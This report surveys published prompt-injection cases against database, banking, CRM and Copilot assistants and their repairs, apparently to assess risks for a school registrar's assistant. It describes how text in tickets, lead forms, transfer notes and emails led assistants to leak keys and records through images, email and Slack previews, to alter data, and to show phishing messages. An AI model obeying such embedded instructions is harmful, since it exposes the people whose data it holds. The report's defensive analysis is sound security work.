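The grading studies are useful for judging an administrator's assistant mainly because the hypothetical attacker writing the text is an ordinary student who wants something. A parent who wants an absence excused is in much the same position.

Job applicants already address automated readers by hiding instructions in their résumés. According to Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, researchers examined 200,000 real résumés submitted to the hiring platform hireEZ and found hidden instructions in at least 1% of them, or about 2,000. The researchers say the practice is growing quickly as tutorials and templates spread.

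University applicants have a similar motive, and a model now reads some of their essays. Fortune (2025) reported on an admissions office whose AI tool can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour, while a human reader needs about two minutes per essay. The office expects to save at least 8,000 hours by having people read less, so fewer people will be able to notice an odd sentence.

Prompt injection can do much less harm in grading than in a registrar's assistant, which reads notes from many families in one prompt and may be able to draft messages or change records. A grader usually has no tools and sees only one student's work, so the worst result is one wrong mark. Developers can also limit the size of that error. In the quiz grader on MPT Solutions, the model only decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and ordinary code calculates the score, so students can't get more than full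 marks, whatever they write.

The grading experiment most similar to the registrar's summary had chatbots mark a whole class at once. Injected text had less effect there, which is mildly encouraging, but this was measured only on the attacker's own mark. A registrar would worry more that one family's note could change what the assistant reports about another pupil. *When AI Is Fooled* examined whether an attack affected the marking of classmates' answers, but only through the researchers' ratings of how coherent the marks and comments were.

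An attack may also be harder to recognise in a school office, where a request in an absence note is normal. A demand for full marks is out of place in an essay, so a model can learn to distrust it. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment relevant to this difference. The experimenters gave Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible questions and asked for a complete set of worked answers. One version of the file also contained a sixth problem that a person looking at the page could not see. Howard reports that both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway.

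Two assistants and one quiz are too small a sample to show how common this is. But the hidden problem looked like part of the job, and a model that firmly refuses to inflate a mark may readily do extra work that seems to belong to its task. The low figures in the Wharton report are therefore probably too optimistic for an administrator's assistant.

Some automated graders are also gaining access to tools. Canvas MCP's *AI meets Canvas LMS* advertises an open-source connector that lets a teacher's AI assistant grade assignments and send messages to students in Canvas. Through such a connector, a student's essay can reach a model that can also message other students. The software directory Glama lists another Canvas connector, which removes students' names from free text and puts markers around untrusted course content before the assistant reads it. Its developer evidently takes the risk seriously,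 but these markers have the same limits as any other warning in a prompt.

### No public case found in a student record system

Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no public demonstration or incident in which text from a student, parent or school employee redirected an assistant inside a student record system. The searches did not cover each product individually, so they could have missed a case that a supplier disclosed only in a technical notice or only to its customers.

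TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026) reports a related case in which Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University, hid text in a midterm question to catch students who gave it to a chatbot. The text redirected the students' own chatbots, which had no access to the university's records. In August 2026 the blog Techdirt reported another related case, in which a litigant without a lawyer hid instructions to AI tools in court filings and hid more after being caught (Masnick and Moody, in *prompt injection*).

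The lack of a public case is weak evidence that school assistants are safe. The products are new, and outsiders can't easily test them because access usually requires a school and the live systems hold children's data. A successful attack might also be mistaken for an ordinary error by the assistant. Graders are easier to test, since anyone with some old essays and an account with an AI company can do it. Security researchers have also had much better access to the databases and helpdesks that businesses use, and have published working attacks on several of them.

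## A support ticket and a payment note read by database assistants

Researchers can test a database assistant without using real records by building a small website, filling it with invented people and connecting a model to it. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) used this method to show that text one user had stored in a database could redirect a chatbot that another user was talking to. The paper appeared in the same year that Greshake and colleagues first described indirect prompt injection.

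Two security companies have since published similar demonstrations on commercial products. In July 2025, General Analysis used a support ticket to make a developer's assistant leak private data from a Supabase database. In April 2026, Blue41 described how the note on a small transfer made the bank bunq's assistant show its user a fraudulent message.

### Text stored in a job database

On the 2023 test site, users could post job adverts with free-text descriptions, and other users could ask a chatbot about them. The researchers built the chatbot with LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. To answer a question, the model first wrote an SQL query. LangChain ran the query, added the results to the prompt and called the model again to finish the answer. Anything a user had typed in a job description could therefore reach the model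 in that second call.

In one attack, a single job advert contained text written to replace the chatbot's answer. When another user asked for the descriptions of the available jobs, the chatbot replied that there were none, although the database had returned all of them. The researchers ran each attack 30 times. This one worked every time on a version of the chatbot that made one query per question, and 60% of the time on a version that could make several. When the attack failed, the chatbot either left out the malicious advert or listed it with the others.

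The second attack needed the version of the chatbot that could make several queries. When another user asked about the jobs, the chatbot changed a third person's email address in the database, then answered with an ordinary list of jobs. Whoever controls an account's email address can often take over the account. The attack worked in all 30 runs.

Pedro and colleagues then tried six other models. The false answer worked on all of them except Tulu, an open model that was too unreliable to test. The change of email address worked fully on only one of the six, Vicuna. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but mentioned the change in the answer or kept repeating it. The researchers think these models struggled with the complicated instructions rather than detected an attack. They could not reproduce the change on GPT-4, which was the hardest to manipulate overall.

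The chatbot's database account could read and change everything, and any restrictions on it were written only in the prompt. The researchers admit this was naive, but they wanted to see how well the model could protect the data by itself. They then tested four defences on an online bookshop with about two million reviews, putting the malicious text in a review.

Removing the chatbot account's write permission stopped the change of email address but not the false answer, which only required the chatbot to read a review and reply. Two other defences, which restricted users to their own data, didn't stop the false answer either, because the user was allowed to read the reviews. Only a second model, which inspected the query results before the chatbot received them, stopped it. Each check added about 0.4 seconds. Pedro and colleagues consider this a partial defence, because an attacker can try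 to fool the second model too.

### What has changed since 2023

The models in that study are long out of date, so its success rates are little guide to how current assistants would perform. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, treat the attack as one example of a wider class, in which an attacker's text passes through a language model to older software that trusts the model's output. In their view, the model usually gives the attacker a new way to reach an existing weakness, sometimes by acting as a confused deputy, rather than creating the weakness itself. They tested seven models on a related attack in the same application and found large differences in how easily it worked.

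Giving a model access to a database has also become easier. In 2023 a developer had to write at least a short program to do it. Now many developers install a ready-made connector that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI assistants to tools and data. A connector can give an assistant built for one purpose, such as writing code, access to records containing text from outsiders.

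### A support ticket read by a coding assistant

Supabase provides databases for websites and apps and publishes an MCP connector for them. General Analysis showed how a customer could use a support ticket to attack a company through this connector. Willison (2025) summarised the demonstration in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, and Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks* describes the set-up in more detail.

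The demonstration used an imaginary company with a support website where customers file tickets and exchange messages with staff. The company's database also held a private table of integration tokens, secret keys that let its software log in to other services. A developer at the company asked the AI assistant built into Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets.

One ticket contained instructions addressed to the assistant. The assistant followed them, read the table of keys and added the keys to the ticket as a new message. The customer who had filed the ticket could then read them.

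This attack meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft through a single connector, whereas he notes that most attacks of this kind depend on a user having combined several. It is also easy to overlook how the data leaves. Adding a row to the company's own database doesn't look like sending data anywhere, but it has the same effect if an outsider can read the row.

The ticket openly gave orders to an AI assistant, so a support agent would probably have found it suspicious, although Weights & Biases says it would not have seemed especially so. But the attack didn't depend on fooling a support agent. The developer had asked for a list of tickets, and the assistant read their full text before the developer had seen any of it.

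### Row-level rules and the exempt account

The imaginary company had protected its data with row-level security, a database feature that controls which rows of a table each person may see. If a customer's browser requested every ticket, the database would check who was logged in and return only that customer's tickets, however the request was worded. Support agents could see the tickets assigned to them or their team. Neither customers nor agents could read the table of keys.

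The developer's assistant connected through an account called "service_role", which is exempt from these rules. Such an account has legitimate uses, because administrative work sometimes requires access to every row. But the assistant also used it to list tickets, which a support agent's account could have done. Neither the customer nor the support agents could read the keys, but the assistant that read the customer's text could.

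If the assistant had used a support agent's account, it might still have followed the text in the ticket. It could then have exposed any other customers' tickets that the agent was allowed to see, but not the keys.

Accounts of the demonstration disagree about whether the assistant "bypassed" the database's row-level security rules. Willison writes that the service_role account does bypass them. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase objects that the connector does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced", but concedes that it may run with higher privileges and did so in this case. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the database applied its rules correctly and those rules exempted the assistant's account. Supabase is right that the demonstration revealed no fault in row-level security itself, but a company that relied on it to keep the keys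 private would still have had them exposed.

### What Supabase changed

Supabase's September 2025 article accepts that the attack could work in the set-up General Analysis described. The author at first disputed the set-up, since professional developers normally test new tools on a separate copy of their data. The author then decided that the set-up was "the new reality", because many people now build software mainly by instructing an AI and often work directly on the database their customers use, without a security team to stop them.

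Supabase already let users make the connector read-only, confine it to one project, or switch off groups of tools. It had introduced these restrictions largely because people feared that a model would delete or alter their data. Its documentation recommended the first two when General Analysis published the demonstration, though Willison wanted it to explain the danger of prompt injection much more clearly.

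Read-only mode would have stopped this leak, because the assistant could not have added the keys to the ticket. But it closes only the route through the database, and an assistant with another tool, such as one for sending email, could still send data out. Read-only mode doesn't prevent false answers either, as Pedro and colleagues found on their bookshop. Supabase says that prompt injection remains the main concern in this mode.

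Supabase also put warnings around query results, telling the model not to follow commands in the results. It tested the warnings on less capable models, which are more vulnerable to manipulation, to make sure the attack failed. It also experimented with separate models that check for dangerous content. The company concluded that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it".

Supabase's main advice, and its strongest remedy, is never to connect an AI assistant to live customer data. Developers can follow this fairly easily because they can write and test code with invented customer data. But a school registrar who asks about this week's absences needs the real records, and so has to depend on Supabase's more limited remedies.

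One of these is human approval of each tool call, which Cursor and similar programs normally require and Supabase recommends leaving on. Supabase also warns that users get tired of approving requests and may approve one while part of it is off the screen. In the demonstration, a developer who read the request carefully might have wondered why listing tickets required access to a table of secret keys.

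In the same article, Supabase announced plans for a stricter mode for projects with real customer data, access keys with narrower permissions, and a connector that would follow a project's existing row-level rules. The connector would address the cause of the leak most directly, because the assistant would no longer need an account exempt from those rules to answer everyday questions.

Supabase has since launched its own hosted version of the connector. A team member recommends it in a forum post, *[MCP Store] Update Supabase MCP listing to use remote server*, because users can log in through Supabase instead of pasting an access key into a settings file. This makes the key harder to steal but does not stop the assistant from following instructions in a ticket. mcp.directory's *Supabase MCP Server*, a guide updated in June 2026, still tells users to turn on read-only mode and limit the connector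 to one project before using it with real data.

### A two-cent bank transfer

Anyone who sends a bank transfer can usually add a short description, which then appears in the recipient's transaction history. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their company, Blue41, used this field to redirect the assistant in bunq's app. They say the bank has more than 20 million customers.

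Blue41 sent a transfer of €0.02 with malicious text in the description. The recipient later asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions. The assistant fetched them, and the model received the description along with the dates and amounts. Its reply included a phishing message, meaning one meant to trick someone into giving away information or access. The message looked like a request from the bank for the user to confirm their identity again.

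The message was unusually convincing because it came from the bank's own assistant in its app. It could also mention the user's real transactions, which an ordinary fraudster would not know. Someone who has learned to ignore suspicious emails and open the banking app instead would have found the fraudulent request there.

Unlike the Supabase attack, the bunq attack did not depend on an account with too much access. The assistant read transactions that the user was entitled to see and sent its answer to that user, so row-level rules would have allowed all of this. The assistant did not send any data to the attacker or change any record. The harm at that point was a false answer, and any worse harm depended on whether the user believed it.

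Vissers and Van hamme do not name the model or say how many attempts they needed. Their demonstration therefore shows that the attack was possible, but not how reliably it would have worked on bunq's customers.

### The filters and the repair

Bunq already had guardrails (safeguards such as filters that look for malicious text). They failed because Blue41 had written the description to resemble ordinary transaction data, so it did not look malicious by itself. It became dangerous only when the assistant put it in a prompt with the user's question. A filter that examines one field at a time is unlikely to detect this.

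Blue41 and the bank discussed several repairs: giving the model fewer fields written by outsiders, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in the assistant's answers, and monitoring its behaviour. Blue41 reports that the two companies then checked the bank's changes together and found that the changes had fixed the vulnerability. Blue41 does not say which repairs the bank made.

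The most dependable of these repairs would be to use ordinary code to keep descriptions from reaching the model, since a reworded attack might still get past clearer labels. tvissers (2026) started an online discussion of the case, titled *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*. In it, Willison, who named prompt injection after SQL injection, called the name a mistake for much the same reason that David C gives.

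Keeping descriptions away from the model also limits what the assistant can do. It can add up a month's payments without them, but it may need them to explain what a particular payment was for. In the same discussion, a commenter suggested letting ordinary software insert the description into the finished answer, so that the user could read it but the model could not. This would work for a list of transactions, but not if the user wanted the assistant to summarise or compare the descriptions, which is closer to what a registrar wants from absence notes.

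### Which facts the companies confirmed

General Analysis and Blue41 both sell AI security, so they benefit when companies worry about prompt injection. Blue41 recommends monitoring how assistants behave, which it offers as a service. Its first two recommendations, to give the model less data and to treat retrieved text as untrusted, are more convincing because a bank could follow them without buying anything from Blue41.

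The Supabase demonstration is better supported because Supabase, whose product it criticised, confirmed the main facts. The company agrees that text in a data field could make an assistant copy private data to where the attacker could see it, and that the connector was running with higher privileges. It also says there had been no reported case of a customer losing data this way. This is only mildly reassuring, because the assistant would have been using the developer's own access, so a theft could easily have looked like the developer's normal work.

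The details of the bunq case come only from Blue41. The bank does not appear to have commented publicly, and a later version of the case study replaces its name with "a leading European bank" without explanation. Blue41's statement that the bank helped check the fix is still some evidence that the problem was real, since bunq could easily have contradicted it.

A separate case makes Blue41's account more plausible. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a related flaw in the assistant of the company's own, unnamed bank. That assistant also read payment references written by outsiders. Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026, and two days later the bank said it should now be fixed. Positive Security retested it that afternoon, and the attack no longer worked.

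## Salesforce Agentforce: three attacks through public web forms

The American company Salesforce sells software that businesses and other organisations use to keep customer records. Its Agentforce platform lets them build AI assistants, which Salesforce calls agents, to read the records and act on them. Between September 2025 and September 2026, three security companies each published a way to steal records through such an assistant: ForcedLeak from Noma Security, PipeLeak from Capsule Security, and SalesBleed from Zenity Labs. In all three, the attacker needed no Salesforce account and only had to fill in a form on a public website.

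### From a public form to an employee's question

The form comes from Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature. A lead is a possible customer, someone who has shown interest in a company but hasn't bought anything yet. The company publishes a form for such people, and Salesforce stores each submission as a new record in the customer database. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example of the people who fill these forms in. (CRM, for customer relationship management, is the trade's name for a customer database.)

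Suppose a visitor to an office furniture company's website leaves a name and an email address and types, "We are moving in March and need forty desks. Please send a price list." A salesperson later asks the assistant to review the new leads and suggest whom to call first. The assistant fetches the records, and the visitor's message goes into the prompt along with the salesperson's question, as Maya's absence note did in the school.

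The lead form is more exposed than the absence note because anyone can fill it in. A parent has to log in to the school's app or call from a number the school has on file, so the school can usually trace a malicious note to an account or a phone. A company can't require leads to identify themselves this way because the form is meant to attract people it doesn't know.

Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, an article on a Russian security news site, points out that a malicious lead could sit unnoticed in the database, and that each new question about it gave the instructions another chance to work. An attack that fails at first may therefore succeed later, when someone asks a different question or the company has switched to a different model.

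SalesBleed was "zero-click", as press reports describe it, in the sense that nobody had to click a link. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) likewise says that it worked without any interaction from the victim. But an assistant still had to process the lead, and in the scenario Antipov describes, it did so because an employee asked it to. Such requests are hard to guard against because asking about new leads is an ordinary use of the product.

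### ForcedLeak: an expired domain on the trusted list

Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and the flaw became public on 25 September. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws, and says it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce professionals, Noma was most concerned about sales and marketing teams whose assistants regularly processed leads from outside.

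Noma put its instructions in a lead form. When an employee asked the assistant about that lead, the assistant also looked up the email addresses of the company's other leads and added an image to its answer. The data left through the image. To display an image, a browser sends a request to the server that holds it, and the web address in that request can include data from the customer database. Whoever runs the server receives that data as soon as the answer appears on the employee's screen. Willison's *ForcedLeak* calls this a "classic" bug of its kind.

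Salesforce already limited where its pages could load images from. It used a content security policy, the list of browser rules that Helme recommended after the Canvas breach. But the policy still allowed images from a domain (the name at the start of a web address) whose registration had expired. Anyone could have registered it, and browsers would then have accepted images from the new owner's server.

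The browser followed its rules, so the fault was in how the list of trusted addresses was maintained. Such a list protects a company only while somebody checks that every address on it still belongs to the right owner.

By 8 September, Salesforce had re-secured the expired domain and begun enforcing a control called Trusted URLs for Agentforce and for Einstein, its other AI brand, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Trusted URLs is meant to block links and images in an assistant's output unless they point to approved addresses. A Salesforce spokesperson told Hackread that the patches prevented Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses, and that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area".

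The spokesperson said only that a route by which data could leave had been closed, and did not promise that Agentforce would now ignore instructions in a lead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* likewise says that Salesforce fixed the problem by enforcing Trusted URLs and recovering the domain.

Salesforce Ben also advises customers to strictly validate whatever outsiders type, use software to detect prompt injection in those fields, and clean data from untrusted sources. Validation works well for a telephone number, because the form can reject anything else, but it can do little for a free-text box, where honest enquiries also contain requests. Hackread relays advice to search existing leads for unusual submissions, which is more useful because Salesforce's fix did not remove any malicious leads already stored.

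### PipeLeak: customer records sent by email

Capsule published PipeLeak on 15 April 2026, along with ShareLeak, a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The attack again began with instructions entered in a public lead form, and it took effect when an employee asked the assistant to review the lead. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the assistant then used one of its ordinary functions to retrieve lead records and emailed them out. Capsule showed that the assistant could retrieve and send many records at once, so one form could expose a large part of a company's list of leads.

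Trusted URLs governs the links and images in an assistant's output, so it does not cover this attack, in which the assistant used an email function that the company had given it. It is reasonable to give a sales assistant this function, since it might well have to answer enquiries. An attacker can use the same function and needs only to change the recipient.

According to Capsule, Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the data exfiltration "configuration-specific", because customers could set the assistant to require human approval for its actions. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and that the underlying problem was an insecure default.

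Salesforce had a fair point that not every customer was equally exposed. An assistant without an email function couldn't have sent the records this way, and an employee who read the draft before approving it might have noticed a long list of other people's details. Capsule overstated its complaint about autonomy, since a company could require approval for outgoing email and let the assistant do everything else alone. But Capsule was right about the default, because if approval is optional, a customer who has never heard of prompt injection gets the riskier version without choosing it.

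It is unclear what Salesforce changed in response. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that both Microsoft and Salesforce issued patches. CSO Online reports a patch only from Microsoft and mentions only the optional approval for Salesforce.

Customers could learn about ShareLeak more easily than about PipeLeak. Microsoft gave ShareLeak a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue that security teams use to track known flaws. CSO Online reports that PipeLeak, although described as critical, did not qualify for one. Salesforce runs Agentforce on its own servers and can fix faults without the customer's help, so a missing catalogue entry often won't matter. It matters more for PipeLeak because, according to Salesforce, the customer's settings determined whether the attack would work. A security team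 that relied on the catalogue would not have been alerted to check those settings.

### SalesBleed: a way past Trusted URLs

Zenity reported three related problems to Salesforce on 1 June 2026 and published them on 24 September. One was in Trusted URLs, the control that Salesforce had started to enforce after ForcedLeak. It parsed certain web addresses incorrectly and allowed some that it should have blocked. The rest of the attack resembled ForcedLeak. A lead submitted through a public form caused the assistant to collect records and put them in the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent them out when it tried to load the image.

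In its demonstration, Zenity extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Poireault quotes Zenity's explanation that the instructions could have requested anything the assistant's query tool could reach, which in a typical set-up "includes accounts, contacts, and more".

Antipov reports that Agentforce could show the employee a message saying that security policy had blocked the content when the request carrying the data had already gone. This is worse than showing no message, because an employee who might have reported an odd answer would reasonably conclude that the protection had worked. Antipov compares this with a flaw found the same month in another AI product, Kiro, where data could leave before the user had pressed the button to allow it.

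### Slack as a route out and a route in

The other two problems involved Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns. When a message contains a link, Slack fetches the linked page to show a preview. If the assistant's message contained a link with customer data in its address, Slack's request for the preview would send that data to the attacker. Nobody had to click the link, and the employee's browser didn't have to load an image.

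Agentforce could still reply in a Slack conversation without asking the user first or clearly showing who had triggered the reply. An outsider could therefore submit a lead that made the company's own assistant post a phishing message to employees.

The attack on bunq's assistant also produced a phishing message, but only the customer who had asked the question saw it. In Slack, the message could reach colleagues who hadn't used the assistant that day and didn't know it had just read a stranger's text. They also couldn't easily check with the person responsible, because the message didn't make clear who that was.

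### Whose access the assistant used

三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, an article on a Japanese security news site, reports that Zenity tested a component of Agentforce that handles general questions about the customer database. In the test environment, the component could read the table of accounts, which holds details of established customers, as well as the table of leads. A model that received text from an unknown enquirer could therefore look up the company's existing customers.

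The assistant was a confused deputy, but reports differ on whose privileges it used. Antipov writes that it could reach other records within the limits of the employee's rights, while 三村 writes that it used legitimate privileges granted to the assistant. Both could be true if the assistant had its own permissions and the software also checked the employee's.

The difference would matter to a company deciding how to protect itself. If the employee's rights set the limit, an attack would expose only the customers that employee can see, which might be a few for a junior salesperson and all of them for a sales director. If the assistant has broad rights of its own, as in the Supabase demonstration, the same data is exposed whoever asks.

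### How long the repairs took

Salesforce fixed the fault in Trusted URLs on 18 August, according to Poireault. Antipov and 三村 say the fix was confirmed on 19 August, so Zenity probably checked it the next day. Poireault says this fix resolved the issues, but work on Slack continued for another month. On 20 August Zenity confirmed that Slack messages now showed who had triggered them. By 21 September it had confirmed the last repair, which by default makes Agentforce ask the user before it takes risky actions in Slack.

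Salesforce took about six weeks to deal with ForcedLeak and sixteen to complete the repairs for SalesBleed. The longer time is understandable because SalesBleed involved three problems and two products. For most of the summer, though, Salesforce knew about a hole in the control that customers had been urged to rely on, and the customers did not. Zenity waited until three days after the last confirmed repair to publish, which also kept the hole secret from any attackers who had not found it themselves.

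The default setting is a change from April, when Salesforce responded to Capsule by pointing to an approval that customers could turn on. The reports on SalesBleed mention the new default only for Slack, so it may not apply to email.

### One way in and several ways out

The table below compares the three attacks. All of them began with a public lead form.

| Attack | Made public | Data taken in the demonstration | Route out | Salesforce's response |
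|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | September 2025 | Leads' email addresses | Image from an expired but trusted domain | Secured the domain and enforced Trusted URLs |
| PipeLeak | April 2026 | Lead records in bulk | Email | Pointed to optional human approval |
| SalesBleed | September 2026 | Company names, deal sizes, email addresses | Image that got past Trusted URLs, or a Slack link preview | Repaired Trusted URLs, labelled Slack messages and required confirmation for risky Slack actions |

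Every fix in the table concerns what the assistant can send or post. None of the published accounts describes a change that stops Agentforce from reading strangers' text or narrows its database access while reading it. 三村 similarly notes that Trusted URLs provide one layer of protection but do not prevent prompt injection itself.

There is still a good case for Salesforce's approach. Blocking data from leaving removes one of Willison's three conditions for data theft, and Trusted URLs does this outside the model, as David C recommends. The flaw Zenity found in Trusted URLs was an ordinary bug in how the software read web addresses, so Salesforce can expect its fix to last.

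Data leaks are hard to prevent in a modern office product because it has so many ways to send data out. Within a year, attacks had used images, email and link previews, all of which were added for good reasons. An engineer who adds a new feature may not realize that it can leak data. Few people would suspect a link preview, for example, because its purpose is to bring information in. Salesforce has to find and control every such route, because an attacker can use any that it misses.

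Human confirmation protects against only some of these attacks. The software can pause for approval before it sends an email or posts in Slack, because these are separate actions. But an image is part of the answer, and the browser requests it as the employee starts to read. A company therefore needs both human confirmation and Trusted URLs, because they protect against different attacks.

Blocking the routes by which data can leave, such as links and images in the assistant's answer, also does not prevent harm inside the database. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes an earlier demonstration by Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, on Salesforce's Einstein, which companies can use to automate tasks such as updating contact details. Bargury planted harmless-looking customer records. When a salesperson later asked a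 routine question, Einstein rerouted customer contacts through attacker-controlled domains.

Narrower access would limit more kinds of harm. An assistant needs only one record to summarise an enquiry, and if it could read nothing else, an attacker who submitted a malicious lead could steal very little. But the assistant could then no longer answer some useful questions, such as whether the enquirer's company is already a customer. Salesforce's customers presumably want those answers, which may be why the component Zenity tested could read both tables.

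Zenity says the same risk exists in any AI assistant that reads records from outsiders, shows links or images in its answers, and has access to sensitive data. For a registrar's assistant, the open question is whether the chat window shows links or images, which a school could ask the supplier. The supplier could leave images out of answers about absences with little loss.

### Whether anyone has used these attacks

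三村 found no public confirmation that anyone had exploited SalesBleed. The press coverage of ForcedLeak likewise describes what an attacker could have done. SecurityWeek reported only that attackers could have used the method, though its headline, that the hack "enabled" data theft, might suggest a real theft.

The OECD entry is the exception, classing the flaws that Capsule found as "exploited in practice". However, the entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, and CSO Online, which saw Capsule's findings before publication, describes only the researchers' own demonstrations. The most likely explanation is that the OECD's system misclassified a demonstration as an attack.

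A real theft would be hard to spot, as in the Supabase case, because the assistant would be using its normal access. The best evidence would be the lead itself, which stays in the database until someone deletes it. A company that searched its old leads, as Hackread's report recommends, would have a fair chance of finding an attempt but might not be able to tell whether it had succeeded.

All three discoveries came from security companies with an interest in publicity. SecurityWeek notes that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its platform for securing AI agents. Salesforce's patches and public statement leave little doubt that ForcedLeak was real. The evidence for the other two is more one-sided, since Capsule is the source for Salesforce's response on PipeLeak, and Poireault's article on SalesBleed includes no comment from Salesforce.

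Criminals may also have had easier ways to get at the same data. Antipov recalls that in late 2025 a compromise of connections between Salesforce and Gainsight, another software supplier, put the data of many Salesforce customers at risk. That incident did not depend on an assistant misreading a lead, and an attacker who can take over a trusted connection has little need to experiment with the wording of a web form.

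## Microsoft Copilot: an email and a SharePoint form

Microsoft sells several AI products under the name Copilot, and researchers have shown how outsiders could extract data through two of them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a ready-made assistant, searches an office worker's emails and files. Organisations use Copilot Studio to build their own agents. An outsider could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, by sending an email. ShareLeak, which Capsule published in April 2026 alongside PipeLeak, let an outsider attack a Copilot Studio agent through a comment in a form that the agent read.

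### What each Copilot can reach

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, along with the organisation's SharePoint sites (internal websites for sharing documents and lists). It then puts whatever looks relevant into the prompt (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can email an employee, and the text of that email can end up in the prompt.

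eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes that the assistant, like Ask Arbor, works with the user's existing permissions. For a registrar, that might mean years of parents' emails and spreadsheets covering the whole school.

In Copilot Studio, the organisation decides what an agent reads and does. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, by the security vendor Adversa AI, lists web chat, mailboxes and SharePoint forms among an agent's text sources, and Outlook and SharePoint among the hundreds of services it can connect to. According to Adversa AI, text from all these sources enters the same prompt with the same authority to use tools. Building an agent takes little programming, so the person who chooses its privileges may be an office manager who doesn't know about prompt injection.

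### EchoLeak: a stranger's email in the search results

Suppose a registrar asks Microsoft 365 Copilot what the school agreed about next year's ski trip. Copilot searches the mailbox and finds several genuine messages and an email from a stranger that appears relevant. It puts them all into the prompt, perhaps with an internal document listing the pupils who have signed up.

In EchoLeak, instructions in the stranger's email made the model put sensitive information from the prompt into its answer. Much as in ForcedLeak, the employee's own software sent the data out in a request it made while displaying the answer. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. According to Ravia, an attacker could obtain anything in the model's prompt, including earlier messages in the conversation and any files that Copilot had fetched.

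However, the attack worked only after the employee asked Copilot a question. Ravia describes Copilot fetching the email in response to a question. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans emails in the background, which might suggest instead that the attack worked as soon as the email arrived. Ravia also says that Aim Labs' test email came up for questions on various topics, so an attacker did not need to know exactly what the employee would ask.

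Microsoft had put several layers of protection in place:

- a classifier, a separate model that screened incoming text for injected instructions
- a filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers
- a content security policy that limited where images could load from
- references in the answer to the material Copilot had used

Each of these protections failed against Aim Labs' attack.

Ravia describes them as best practice, so carelessness doesn't explain the failure. A patient researcher can study each layer separately and combine the results later, so several layers give less protection than they would against an attacker who had to get past all of them at the first attempt. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that the team had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated, an effort few parents or students would make.

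### The design behind the flaw

Gruss attributes the problem to agents using trusted and untrusted data in "the same 'thought process'". Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses those of a more powerful one, which is the problem Hardy called the confused deputy.

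Ravia argues that a more specific name will help people develop more specific protections. Aim Security sold such protections, so it had a commercial reason to define a new category. The category is still useful because it concerns what the model does with an email, which is easier to specify than what makes an email malicious. A parent can reasonably email the school to ask for something, but the text of that email should not determine which confidential records appear in an answer to the registrar.

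*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends separating external emails from internal documents within the prompt, and says this could have blocked the attack. One suggestion is to put tags around the external text and tell the model not to obey it, which has the same weakness as Supabase's warnings. The paper also proposes access controls based on where each piece of text came from. Ordinary code could enforce these by keeping a stranger's email out of any prompt that contains confidential files, but Copilot could then no longer answer a question that needed both, such as whether a builder's quote fits the school's budget.

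### Five months to a repair

Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to Gruss, Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found more problems in May. It finished the repair on its own servers that month, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed some of the delay to its novelty, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Salesforce dealt with ForcedLeak in about six weeks, but by then Microsoft and Aim Labs had published a very similar case.

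As far as Aim Labs knew, no setting or change in users' behaviour could have prevented the attack. Microsoft's customers were therefore in a weaker position than Supabase's, who could at least have switched their connector to read-only mode. However, Microsoft's customers did not have to do anything to get the fix.

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real organisation. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft ruled out exploitation "in the wild" in its disclosure. Microsoft runs the service, so it was better placed than its customers to look for signs of an attack. However, its statement to Goldman did not explain how it had checked.

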